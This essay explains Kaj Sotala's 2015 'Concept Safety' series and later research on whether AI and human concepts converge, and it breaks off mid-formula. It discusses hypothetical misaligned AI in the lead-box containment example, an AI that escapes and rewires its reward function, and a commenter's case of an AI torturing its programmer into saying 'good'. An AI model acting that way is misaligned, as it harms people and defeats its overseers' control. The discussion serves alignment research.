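# Kaj Sotala's Concept Safety Series (2015)

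## What is the Concept Safety series, and why would an AI's concepts matter for its values?

Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015) is a series of four posts on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. It is about concepts, the categories a mind uses to group things and situations (dog, theft, being indoors). Many people worried at the time that a powerful AI might categorize the world so differently from us that it would misunderstand any instruction or lesson we gave it. In *You Are What You Eat* (2015), the philosopher Andy Clark called the idea that intelligent machines would be alien to us a common theme in recent writing, but he was not so sure it was right. Sotala looks for reasons to think the difference between human and AI concepts might be small, and then considers what to do if it grows.

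In the first post, dated 14 April 2015, Sotala asks whether an AI and a person would come to categorize the world in similar ways, and how anyone could check. The second, published within the next five days, is about an AI that starts with human concepts and then acquires ones that people lack. In the third, *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (19 April 2015), Sotala asks what concepts are for and whether an AI could use the answer to carry its old values into a new way of thinking. The fourth and last is about an AI that has several pictures of the world at once, and which of them it should use when it reasons about its goals. Sotala's sequence page, also titled *Concept Safety* and dated 2 October 2019, lists the four posts in order and describes concepts as tools for achieving our values.

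### The lead box

Sotala takes his opening problem from a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on how to control an AI that only answers questions. One way to keep such an AI harmless is to give it rules, such as the paper's example "stay within this lead box here". A person understands this rule immediately, but it is hard to write it so precisely that a machine cannot misread it. The rule would have to settle whether the AI has left the box if a copy of its program runs on a computer next door, or if a person outside carries out its plans. Each answer needs further terms that are no easier to define than those in the original rule.

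Armstrong and his co-authors therefore look at a second method, in which people tell the AI whether its behaviour is good or bad and the AI works out the rule. They doubt this would produce the right rule either. People are good at drawing the correct general lesson from such feedback, they point out, but people share a genetic design. Their example is sharing, which they trace partly to an inborn disposition to return favours. A machine without that disposition could receive the same praise and scolding as a child and learn a different idea of sharing. Learning from reward has a good record, they say, but it is "neither a panacea nor a guarantee".

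Sotala's answer comes from a paper he wrote for the AAAI-15 Workshop on AI and Ethics. He starts from the claim that an advanced AI may have to act on concepts like well-being or rights, which nobody can formally define by listing conditions that every case meets and nothing else does. An engineer might still teach a machine such a concept without a definition, much as a parent can teach a child what the moon is by pointing at it, but the machine has to learn in a way that leads it to the intended concept. Sotala reviews evidence that the human brain builds its concepts using a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms, and suggests that an AI built on similar rules might arrive at similar concepts.

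In an older post on his personal blog, xuenay, Sotala explains why he expected little from writing concepts into an AI by hand. A cat can be described as a four-legged predator with a tail, but explaining "predator" requires concepts from biology and behaviour, which need explaining in turn. All these connected concepts would also have to be in a format that the AI could extend through its own learning.

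The workshop paper's abstract lists four difficulties. Human thought is embodied, so some concepts may depend on having a body like ours. It also carries vestiges of evolution under conditions that no AI has faced, possibly including the disposition behind sharing. Concepts are social, in that people keep adjusting what they mean by a word to match what others mean by it. Finally, checking whether the method had worked would require comparing the machine's representations with human ones. A draft called these difficulties "complications", but Sotala changed the wording to "major challenges" after a reader objected that the paper treats most of them as core problems.

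The reader's point was reasonable. In the comments under the first post, Sotala allows that getting an AI's starting concepts close enough to ours might take "a very human-like design including a humanoid body", which would involve much more than copying a few simple rules. The post itself discusses a related hypothesis, that the data might lead quite different learners to the same concepts, and draws on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and brain scans.

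The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, recommended a $20,000 grant for the programme, according to its page *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning* (2023). The grant was for a literature review and some experiments. The project would test whether deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, could learn "moral concepts", the concepts people use to define their moral values. It would also study how far rewards shape our concepts and values. *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) describes the same project, so the recommendation was made by September 2016.

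### Concepts, models and two kinds of value

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a concept is. In his encyclopedia article *Concepts* (2024), Nicholas Shea calls concepts "recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts". For example, the thought that birds fly uses one concept for birds and another for flying. Sotala uses the word more loosely, for any representation in a brain or a machine, conscious or not, that groups situations or things together. In this sense, a game-playing program that treats certain positions alike has a primitive concept of them.

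A world-model is the internal model an agent uses to predict what will happen. The term has become popular again, and *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) uses it in much the same sense, to mean an AI's internal representation of the world. An ontology is the set of things and properties that such a model uses to describe the world. Two models can predict the same landing spot for a ball even if one represents balls and the other represents only particles.

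Value learning means building an AI that learns what people value and acts on it, rather than one with a fixed list of goals, as in older designs. In Daniel Dewey's 2011 version, which Sotala discusses on xuenay, the AI considers many candidate utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how good they are), weights each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest weighted average score. Sotala calls this a reasonable starting point but objects that it gives neither the AI nor its builders a way to judge whether a candidate is correct.

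"Value" also has a technical sense, which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Reward is what a state pays now. Value is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it chooses well. Sotala's example is a state A that pays 0 but from which the agent can move to a state B that pays 5. The reward of A is 0 and its value is 5. Most systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, and supposing that nothing more follows after B,

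V(A) = R(A) + 0.9 × V(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

Neither number is a value in the everyday sense of something a person cares about. Sotala tries to connect the two senses in the third post and in a 2016 paper on human values.

### From concepts to values

Sotala does not set out the case for caring about an AI's concepts as a numbered argument, but one can assemble it from the first post and the workshop paper:

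1. An AI's goals refer to something in its world-model. "Stay in the box" can only guide a system that represents boxes and being inside them.
2. For many of the goals people would most like to give an AI, nobody can write down the exact conditions under which something counts.
3. So the AI has to learn those categories from examples or feedback.
4. Any finite set of examples fits many categories, and which one the AI settles on depends on how it tends to group things.
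5. If it groups things as people do, it will probably extend the goal to new cases as people would. If it does not, it can pass every test in training and still do something later that nobody wanted.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom see the danger in step 4. Sotala accepts the step but thinks feedback conveys more information than the labels alone. When people say which acts count as leaving the box, their answers follow from a certain way of viewing the world, and an AI that learned to predict those answers might also learn that view. He claims only that this could happen, given the right learning algorithms.

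In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Bruna, Sucholutsky and colleagues later put the premise more strongly, arguing that we and an AI must align the concepts we use to understand the world before we can even try to align its values with ours. If this literally means that the AI must think the way we do, it is too strong, because an AI might do most of its thinking in concepts foreign to us and still translate them reliably into ours. The argument above requires only that the human concept exist somewhere in the system, in a form that its goals can refer to.

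### Understanding without caring

Even a perfect match between human and AI concepts would not determine the AI's motives, as a commenter called Houshalter argued under the first post. Houshalter accepted that an AI could learn what people mean by their words, but asked what would stop it from concluding that "good" and "bad" are only words from the programmer. Such an AI might torture the programmer into saying "good" over and over, because it "understands what you mean, it just doesn't care".

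Another commenter, Kyre, replied that the training data would include pictures and videos of torture labelled "bad". Kyre hoped that with enough varied examples, the perverse readings of "good" would become so contrived that the intended one would be the simplest left. This helps less than it seems to, because the hypothesis "good is whatever the programmer labels good" also predicts that torture scenes are labelled "bad". It even predicts the programmer's mistaken labels, which the intended reading does not. The difference between the two readings affects what the AI does once it can influence the labelling, and by then it is late to correct it.

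Sotala replied that the slogan describes an AI whose builders have already failed to make it care. His strategy aims to prevent that failure. Before letting the AI out of the box, the builders would give it an understanding of the world close to the human one and ground its goals in that understanding. The AI would then act mainly on values it had internalised, and no longer for the programmer's approval. He wrote that this was not a complete solution "or even a complete subsolution", and that if things went badly the AI might still escape and rewire its own reward function.

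The reply seems right but incomplete. A goal has to be stated in some terms, and it is better to use terms the AI shares with us. But to answer Houshalter, Sotala would also need to explain how an AI gets from having a concept to wanting what the concept refers to, and the series offers little on that. In the comments on the third post, he said he had deliberately left the mechanism for setting the initial goals vague because he did not feel he had a good answer.

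### Reading values off behaviour

Jacob Cannell, who wrote many of the comments under the first post, suggested filling the gap by combining Sotala's approach with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers the utility function that best explains the actions. He proposed training a large model on human behaviour and having the AI adopt as its own goal the part of the model that represents what people are trying to achieve. No one would have to define anything, and there would be no reward button for the AI to seize.

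Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that this would work even under ideal conditions. In what he called the "very easy goal inference problem", you have unlimited time and know exactly what a person would do in every possible situation, and you have to work out which outcomes are good and which are bad. Cannell's plan requires a solution to this problem, and Christiano had seen no meaningful progress towards one.

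Cannell thought the problem was tractable. Given unlimited computing power, a program could search through all possible models of the person and keep the ones that best explain the data. The programmer would only need to specify, in perhaps a few hundred lines of code, the model's general form: a reinforcement learner with a slot for its utility function.

Christiano answered that nothing would make the search put the person's values in the slot. People are imperfect at getting what they want, so a model that assumes they pursue some goal perfectly will predict their behaviour badly, and the search will select whichever model predicts better. Suppose a chess player finds the best move in 900 positions out of 1,000. The hypothesis that she wants to win and plays perfectly gets 100 moves wrong, while the hypothesis that she wants to make exactly the moves she makes gets none wrong. A stronger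 player given that second goal would reproduce her blunders. Adding an account of her errors would fix the first hypothesis, but the account would have to cover what she overlooks and why. Christiano suspected that such an account of human behaviour in general would be as complex as the brain itself.

At this point Cannell wrote the model out. The worth of an action *a* in a state *s* is a sum over the states *s′* that might come next (with a slip in the last term corrected):

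Q(s, a) = Σ p(s, a, s′) [R(s′) + g V(s′)]

Here p is the probability that the world-model assigns to reaching *s′*, R is the reward there, and g is the discount factor. (Cannell leaves the next state's reward undiscounted, unlike the 4.5 above, but this is only a difference in convention.) Because the formula multiplies p by R, the program can explain a choice by adjusting either the world-model or the reward. Cannell conceded that the search could set the reward to 1 everywhere and put everything else into the world-model.

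Cannell proposed to solve this by training the world-model first, partly on data in which nobody acts, and limiting it to the size of the human cortex. Christiano replied that the substitution can also go the other way, as in the chess example, where the reward function absorbs the player's habits. Cannell maintained that his revised version handles this too. It is hard to see how, since fixing the world-model in advance does not by itself restrict what goes into the reward function.

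They did agree that, in a smaller experiment, a program that inferred the scoring of an Atari game from watching experts would probably outplay one that merely copied them. Christiano thought a learner could do this by strongly preferring simple rewards, and so treating some of the experts' moves as mistakes. Without such a preference, he thought, most or all existing methods would end up doing whatever the experts most often do. A game score is simple, but it is much less clear whether what people value in life is simple too. Cannell came to think that the approach, "if taken all the way", seems to require reverse engineering the brain.

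Christiano's argument is stronger. Each of Cannell's repairs relies on an assumption about how people fall short of their aims, which even a complete record of behaviour does not contain. This does not defeat Sotala's proposal, because he meant to teach the AI mainly through feedback and mentioned inverse reinforcement learning only as one possible way to set its goals. Christiano preferred to have an AI learn how a person would answer if asked whether things seem to be going well. The AI then doesn't have to guess at hidden goals, but it depends on what people say, so Houshalter's example of a programmer saying "good" under torture becomes a problem again.

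## Would an AI learn the same concepts as people, and how could anyone tell?

Sotala's workshop paper proposed giving an AI something like the brain's own rules for learning concepts. In the first post, Sotala considers whether that might be unnecessary. For a given task and a given kind of data, there may be one best way to organise the data, which any good enough learner will tend to find. If so, an AI and a person could end up with similar concepts even though they learn by quite different mechanisms. (John Wentworth later developed a related idea under the name of natural abstractions.)

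### Words as points in a space

Sotala's main evidence in 2015 was word embeddings. A program learns them by working on a language task, such as telling valid sentences from invalid ones. It gives each word a list of numbers, which sets the word's position in a space, and adjusts the lists to improve its answers. Nobody tells it what the words mean, but related words end up near each other, and some relationships between words correspond to directions in the space.

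Suppose, to take invented figures, that each word has only two numbers:

man = (0.1, 0.1), woman = (0.1, 0.9)

king = (0.9, 0.2), queen = (0.9, 0.9)

Adding (0, 0.8) to "man" gives "woman". Adding the same amount to "king" gives (0.9, 1.0). The nearest word to that point is "queen", which is 0.1 away, and every other word is at least 0.8 away. Real embeddings have far more numbers per word, but Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found in 2013 that the same arithmetic roughly works in them. Sotala's explanation is that a program has to accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject "the king sat on her throne", which makes the difference between male and female words useful.

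Sotala takes two further results from an essay by Christopher Olah. In one, researchers trained English and Chinese word embeddings in a single space and required known translations to lie close together. Other translation pairs that the researchers had not specified also ended up close together. Olah pictures the two languages as having similar shapes, so that aligning them at enough points also aligns the rest.

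In the other result, a program learned to place photographs of dogs near the word "dog", and likewise for other classes. It then put photographs of cats, a class it had never trained on, in roughly the right place. A Stanford group did this with eight known classes and two unknown ones, and a Google group with 1,000 known classes. The Google systems could miss the exact word, but could tell unfamiliar classes apart if they were different enough, such as a snake and an armadillo.

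Sotala himself raises the objection that these programs picked up human categories because they learned from sentences people wrote, and that an AI that learned about the world on its own might not. The objection also applies to the picture experiments, because they placed the pictures in a space made of words. Sotala calls the criticism fair, but replies that an AI could pick up human concepts from feedback in the same way, as in the lead box example.

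This answer changes Sotala's original hypothesis that the task and the data determine which concepts any learner forms. The answer assumes only that an AI can pick up human concepts from data that people produce. That is easier to believe, and it may be enough for an AI that learns mostly from human writing, as language models do. But it gives no reason to expect an AI to form human concepts from data that people did not produce.

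### Is there one best way to organise the data?

Jacob Cannell argued in the comments that Sotala was too cautious in treating convergence as a hypothesis, because it follows from the definition of "optimal". He said that for fixed data, success criteria and computational limits, there can be only one best solution, apart from different ways of encoding it. Real learners never reach that solution, but Cannell said the range of possible solutions narrows to one as they get closer.

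Sotala replied that this leads to shared concepts only if the same organisation is best for both biological cells and digital computers, and if the brain has evolved to use something close to it. He thought the first condition was probably false if taken literally, but that builders could get round this by accepting an organisation that isn't the best one for a digital machine. Whether the brain is near the optimum probably depends on the subject. People who judge an object by both sight and touch combine the two almost as Bayesian statistics prescribes. But abstract mathematics is so recent in evolutionary terms that Sotala expected the brain to represent it badly.

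Cannell noted that the first stage of vision in the cortex breaks an image down with Gabor filters, which pick out stripes and edges at a particular angle and scale, and that most layered machine-vision systems learn similar filters from natural images. He also thought the cortex learns everything from vision to physics with one general algorithm. Sotala saw good evidence for that, but pointed out that evolution could still have tuned the algorithm towards what our ancestors most needed to learn, such as how to deal with other people.

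A commenter called torekp asked whether anyone knows what criteria the brain was optimised for, so that we could give an AI the same ones. This is a serious gap, because Cannell's argument promises the same solution only to learners with the same criteria. (Sotala himself argues in the third post that concepts depend on rewards.)

The claim that solutions shrink to a point is also wrong as a general rule, because a problem can have very different solutions that are almost equally good. The function f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.01x has its lowest value, about −0.01, near x = −1, but it also falls to about 0.01 near x = 1. A learner that settled near x = 1 would have almost the best possible score but be far from the best answer. Finding out whether concept learning is like this requires experiments.

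### Reading concepts from the brain

Sotala turns to neuroscience for a way to compare concepts. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) explain the method in *Multivariate cross-classification* using apples and bananas. Volunteers look at the two fruits in a brain scanner, and a classifier (a program that learns to sort data into classes) learns to tell from the scans which fruit they are looking at. Then the volunteers touch the fruits instead. If the classifier still guesses better than chance, despite having had no data from touch, the brain's responses to seeing and touching a banana must have something in common.

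Testing the classifier on a different kind of data from its training data is essential. In a 2008 experiment that Kaplan and colleagues review, people made or watched the gestures from rock, paper, scissors. In one brain region, a classifier could tell the gestures apart both when people made them and when they watched them, but it failed when trained on data from one activity and tested on data from the other. The region carried information about both activities, possibly in two different codes.

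Shinkareva, Malave and colleagues (2011), in *Commonality of neural representations of words and pictures*, showed people written names and line drawings of tools and dwellings. A classifier trained on brain responses to the drawings could tell tools from dwellings in the responses to words, and the reverse also worked. For each participant, they also trained a classifier on everyone else's responses to words and tested it on that participant's responses to drawings. Sotala reports that this worked reliably (p < 0.05) for 8 of the 12 participants. Chance alone would produce about 0.6 successes in 12 attempts at that threshold, so the result is hard to dismiss. It is also modest, since the classifier only had to distinguish two very different categories and did not do so reliably for a third of the participants.

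Sotala took the result as a sign that people of similar background have fairly similar concepts, and made two proposals for AI. The first is to build a translation between a person and a machine, like the one between the English and Chinese embeddings. Researchers would record a person's brain activity and an AI's internal activations for the same set of concepts, then align the two sets of recordings in a shared space. If they could then use the person's brain activity for "cat" to find the AI's representation of cats, the person and the AI would probably have very similar systems of concepts. The test is informative only if "cat" was not among the concepts used for the alignment.

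His second proposal is to make the AI's concepts more human during training. The AI would learn to make predictions as usual, but a classifier trained on human brain data would also have to recognise its concepts. The classifier can't be applied directly to the AI's activations, because brain scans and activations are lists of different lengths that measure different things, so this proposal also needs some kind of translation. Once the AI has been trained to satisfy the classifier, passing it is no longer much evidence that the AI's concepts are human-like, so the builders need a different test.

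*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) follows a similar plan and includes a check of this kind. It compares the models' representations of images with people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. The choices come from a database of 4.7 million answers by 12,340 people.

Cannell suggested a more direct way to find out what an AI is thinking. A language module would put the AI's internal states into sentences, and the builders would log these as a running monologue. Sotala found this interesting but pointed out that the AI's world-model would keep changing, so the module would need constant retraining, and nobody could be sure which new concepts the training examples should describe. Cannell replied that the builders could train the module together with the rest of the AI, so that the module's language adapts as the AI's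 concepts change. This keeps the monologue up to date only if the training rewards accuracy, which is hard for people to judge when they can't see inside the AI.

### Do AI models converge with each other?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, under which neural networks' internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. This is close to Sotala's hypothesis but adds that convergence increases with capability.

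In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a strong version of the idea that different models learn similar representations. They used models that turn passages of text into vectors (lists of numbers). Different models give the same passage completely different vectors. Lining up the English and Chinese embeddings required some known translations, but Jha and colleagues used no matched pairs. They trained a network called vec2vec to translate between two models' vectors, using a million passages encoded by one model and a million different passages encoded by the other. The training pushed vec2vec to produce translations that are hard to tell from the second model's real vectors, preserve the relationships between passages, and return to the starting point when translated back.

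To test it, they translated the vector for a passage and looked for the nearest of 8,192 vectors from the target model. Between Granite and GTR, two models with different underlying designs, the nearest was the right one 99% of the time, compared with 0% without translation. The method did much worse with CLIP, a model that learned partly from images. From Granite to CLIP it found the right vector 35% of the time, and from GTE, another text model, it almost never did. On medical records, which are very unlike the Wikipedia-based training data, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%, and the perfect scores were between models with the same underlying design.

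So text models share enough structure to translate between them without a dictionary, which is stronger evidence than Sotala had in 2015. But they all learned from human writing, so the objection he raised about word embeddings also applies to them.

Comparing image models with text models should be a better test, but their similarity is hard to measure. Huh and his co-authors gave the models matching pictures and texts and scored how similarly the two kinds arranged them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such scores can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Larger models use more numbers to represent each item, which raises chance similarity on many measures. They also have more layers (stages of processing), so researchers who report the best match between any two layers have more chances to find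 a high one.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the texts so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and compute the best score again. They repeat this many times and find the threshold *t* that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, a raw score *s* above the threshold becomes

(s − t) / (1 − t),

and anything below it becomes 0. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17.

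They applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 pictures paired with texts. On one measure of the overall arrangement, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure that counts only shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are.

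Others dispute this reading. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the way the correction handles the best match over layers can alone remove the trend, so it is still unclear whether the overall arrangement converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they measure neighbours or the overall arrangement.

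Agreement about neighbours might be enough for Sotala's purposes. A concept in his sense groups things together, and grouping depends more on which things are close to each other than on exactly how close they are. Such agreement helps less at the edges of a category, where an AI would look for a way out of its box that doesn't count as "leaving the box".

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a different reason for caution. It compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and finds that models with random, untrained parameters are more alike than trained ones. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design rather than from their having discovered the same facts about the world. The trained models are alike mainly in the stages that process the input, and they are most alike on hard problems, where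 their reasoning fails.

### Do they converge with people?

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave AI models the odd-one-out task and collected 4.7 million choices covering 1,854 objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now old. From the choices, Du and colleagues derived 66 numbers for each object, one per dimension, so that objects a model tends to keep together have similar numbers. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, including one related to animals and another to fine-grained patterns.

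The resulting arrangement resembled the human one and matched activity in several brain regions, including areas that respond to faces and places. This is a step towards Sotala's first proposal, although matching patterns of activity is easier than using one person's thought of a cat to find the AI's concept of a cat. Du and colleagues describe the two sets of representations as fundamentally similar but "not identical".

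Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) came to a less encouraging conclusion in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, along with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). They then used a program to group the items by their internal representations in more than 40 language models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layer.

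The models' concepts matched people's less well on typicality. If a model represented typicality as people do, its vector for "robin" should be closer to its vector for "bird" than its vector for "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. But distance from the category's name is a crude measure, and a model may have knowledge of typicality that only shows up when it answers questions. This might be why Du and colleagues, who worked from the models' choices, found more agreement.

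Model size made surprisingly little difference. A version of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 on the categories, equalling or beating models a hundred times larger. Word embeddings from the years when Sotala was writing did about as well as much newer models. If greater ability brought learners closer to human concepts, the large models should have scored higher.

Shani and colleagues also scored each way of grouping the items by how compactly it summarised them, and the models' groups scored better than the human categories. If compactness is what makes a grouping good, the brain is not near the optimum, contrary to an assumption Cannell's argument needs. But the comparison favours the models, because the score depends partly on how tightly each group's members cluster in an embedding space, and the program that formed the models' groups was designed to find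 tight clusters. Compactness also didn't predict models' scores on a standard knowledge test, so it may be the wrong thing to optimise.

Training can bring a model closer to human judgement. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) compares two vision models that started from the same base, one trained towards human similarity judgements and the other a control. People rated the similarity of the 200 image pairs on which the models disagreed most. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the aligned model and −0.12 with the control. The choice of pairs exaggerates the gap, because ratings that agree with one model on these pairs will disagree with the other, but people still clearly agreed more with the aligned model.

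### The same word for different concepts

These experiments are mostly about objects and everyday categories such as birds and furniture. An AI could match people on all of them and still have a different idea of well-being.

It is also unclear what a similarity score can establish. Suppose part of an AI becomes active whenever the AI sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow at dusk. That part might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow at dusk". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis can't resolve it, and so risk mistaking an accidental correlation for a shared representation. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks.

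Rane and colleagues, who want to align an AI's concepts with ours before its values, give a real example of the problem. An image classifier learned to label snow as "wolf" because its pictures of wolves had snow in the background. Nobody would have noticed the mistake by testing the classifier on ordinary pictures of wolves.

They illustrate the link to values with a child and an adult dividing some juice. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same quantity into both. The two might agree that equal shares are fair and still quarrel about who got more, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume, and discussing fairness further would not help. This supports their claim that shared values are of little use without shared concepts, although a child who learned about volume could still simply want more juice.

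Rane and colleagues don't think similar representations guarantee that an AI will use a concept the way people do, and they don't expect training to settle the matter permanently. People often discover that they mean different things by a word only when a conversation goes wrong, and then they adjust. Rane and colleagues think an AI will have to be able to do the same.

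## What happens to an AI's values when it learns a concept people lack?

An AI that starts out with concepts very like ours might not keep them. If it can change its own design, it could add new senses or new ways of thinking, and end up sorting the world by features that people can't perceive or imagine. In the second post, Sotala asks how this would affect values that the AI learned in human terms.

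### Two definitions of a concept

Sotala uses two definitions of a concept, which he considers compatible. One describes a concept from the outside, as a pattern of activity in the brain. When you think of a dog, patterns for how dogs look and sound become active together, perhaps along with those for throwing a ball. The brain combines signals from the separate senses in stages, and activating a high-level pattern also reactivates the lower-level ones. Even abstract concepts might fit this account. Someone's concept of a derivative may consist partly of the procedures they learned for calculating derivatives.

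The other definition, from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, describes a concept from the inside. He starts with quality dimensions, the ways experiences can differ, such as temperature, weight or pitch. The dimensions of colour are hue, saturation and brightness, and the concept "blue" is a region in the space they form. The dimensions describe experience rather than physics, so hues form a circle even though wavelengths lie along a line. Nothing can have a hue without a brightness, and Gärdenfors calls dimensions that depend on each other this way integral. A domain, such as colour, is a set of integral dimensions that is separable from all the others. More complicated concepts are regions in spaces that combine several domains.

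Gärdenfors thinks that much of the work of learning a concept is gaining a new dimension, and that dividing it up to match examples is then comparatively easy. For example, children don't separate the volume of a liquid from its height in the glass until about age five, and three- and four-year-olds confuse big with bright.

The same thing could happen to an AI whose values refer to regions in an N-dimensional space. When the space gains another dimension, those values don't determine where the regions end along it.

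### A square in Flatland

Sotala illustrates this with Flatland, the two-dimensional world of Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel. To put numbers on it, suppose the Flatlanders have made a unit square off limits, so that nobody may enter a point (x, y) where x and y both lie between 0 and 1. They teach the rule by example: (0.5, 0.5) is off limits and (1.5, 0.5) is fine. Then they discover height, z. Everything they have ever seen was at z = 0. Two of the rules they might now adopt are:

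- Column: stay out if x and y are between 0 and 1, whatever z is.
- Cube: stay out if x, y and z are all between 0 and 1.

Both rules give the right answer for every past example. At the point (0.5, 0.5, 2), above the square, the column rule forbids entry and the cube rule permits it. More examples at z = 0 won't help us choose between them. Infinitely many other rules also fit the examples, since the ceiling could be at any height.

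A commenter suggested choosing the simplest rule that fits, perhaps measured by the length of the shortest program for it. Another objected that very short programs can behave in ways that seem wild to people, so an AI that preferred them might generalise in ways we couldn't understand. Even if the simplest rule is easy to understand, it may not be what the Flatlanders want. Here it is probably the column rule, because that rule ignores z. In the third post, Sotala imagines that the Flatlanders avoid the square because monsters live there. The column rule needlessly closes off safe space if the monsters can't reach above height 1, but if they can fly, the cube rule lets Flatlanders go where the monsters can eat them.

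### Concepts as tools for getting reward

The reason for a rule can therefore settle cases that the examples leave open. To turn this into a general method, Sotala asks why creatures have concepts at all. As a very rough approximation, he divides the brain into a reward function, which responds to things like food and injury, and a learner, which tries to get as much reward as possible. Suppose that some action in state s1 brings a reward, and that the creature can reach s1 in one step from s2, s3, s4 or s5. It should then form a common concept for s2 to s5, and this concept should be closer to its concept of s1 than to its concept of a state many steps away. If the reward in s1 is 5 and the discount factor is again 0.9, a state one step away has a value of 4.5 and a state ten steps away has a value of only about 1.7.

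Sotala's evidence that a machine can organise things this way is a program that the AI company DeepMind described in 2015. It learned to play 49 Atari games and matched or beat human players at 29 of them. The researchers mapped its internal representations of situations in Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at rows of descending aliens. Situations lay close together if their values were similar and apart if their values differed, regardless of how they looked on the screen. Sotala says the program had learned "a primitive concept space".

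This is weaker support than it seems, because the map shows the network's last layer before it outputs its estimates of value, where one would expect situations to be arranged by value. The map also doesn't show whether the program had any concept of a ship, a shield or a bullet, or whether it could adapt if the ship had to shoot from the top of the screen to the bottom, two questions a commenter raised.

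Sotala argues that people also differ from most such programs in that their reward functions change. If you praise a child for sharing toys, the child eventually starts to enjoy sharing and no longer needs the praise. Any practical reinforcement learner also comes to assign value to whatever leads to reward, as another commenter replied, but the program's estimate will fall again if the rewards stop, while the child may stay generous for life. Sotala therefore defines our values as concepts that group together situations in which we previously got rewards, and that have become rewarding in themselves.

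This suggests that an AI that learns a new dimension should consider the ways it could redraw the affected concept and pick the one that best serves its existing values. It must judge the options using its old values and its old model of the world, because if it could revise that standard along with the concept, it could make its goals trivially easy to meet. Often little will need redrawing. Children who discover volume, for example, rarely face a crisis, because few of their values depend on it and they can find out by experiment which glass holds more juice.

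Sotala hopes the method would also work for an AI that learns quantum mechanics and finds that "location" is no longer well defined. Stuart Armstrong later worked on a similar problem under the name "concept extrapolation", which he discusses in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

### Who owns the air above a farm?

Aircraft raised a legal problem much like the Flatland one. American law traditionally followed the column rule, giving landowners everything above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". This did little harm until people could fly. Sotala guesses that the rule changed because a plane flying high enough doesn't hurt the landowner, and because flying would be hopeless if every owner along the route had to agree. He also suggests that nobody could have enforced a ban before radar. He adds that some landowners no doubt cared more about total control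 of their land than about other people's travel.

As evidence, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) quotes the Supreme Court opinion in *United States v. Causby* (1946), in which Justice William O. Douglas called the air "a public highway". The full opinion is more complicated, because the landowners, the Causbys, won. They kept chickens near an airport in North Carolina. Military planes coming in to land passed 83 feet above the ground, 67 feet above their house. About 150 chickens died by flying into the walls in fright, and the family had to give up the business.

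Congress had already opened the air above the minimum safe altitude to the public. For airliners that minimum was 500 feet by day, and these flights were far below it. Douglas rejected the old doctrine that a landowner owns the air up to the heavens. But he held that owners must control the "immediate reaches" above their land, since otherwise nobody could build or plant a tree. He declined to say exactly how high those reaches go. He wrote that flights take an owner's property if they are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land.

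This supports Sotala better than the line he quotes. Douglas drew the boundary by asking what people need from owning land, rather than choosing the column or a cube with a fixed ceiling. But frequency was a new dimension as well as height, and the Court sent the case back partly because the lower court had not said how often or how low the planes could fly, or what type they could be. People's values also led them to different answers. Two of the seven justices dissented, and one, Hugo Black, wanted to leave such adjustments to Congress. The people affected could complain and others had to listen, whereas in Sotala's method the AI does the weighing by itself.

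### Feelings as the carrier of value

In the 2016 paper, Sotala uses the same case to argue that a utility function is not a good definition of human values. A preference for ownership to extend upwards forever doesn't include the reasons behind it, so it offers no guidance once there are planes. People's choices also don't always reflect what they want. In one test, children pointed at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and then received the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five, although they understood the rule. Someone who looked only at their choices would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

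Sotala's alternative starts from evolution. Natural selection favours fitness, but no animal can observe its own lifetime fitness, so animals evolved to find other things rewarding. Following work by Singh and others, he describes the best reward function *r* as the one that maximises

E[F(h)],

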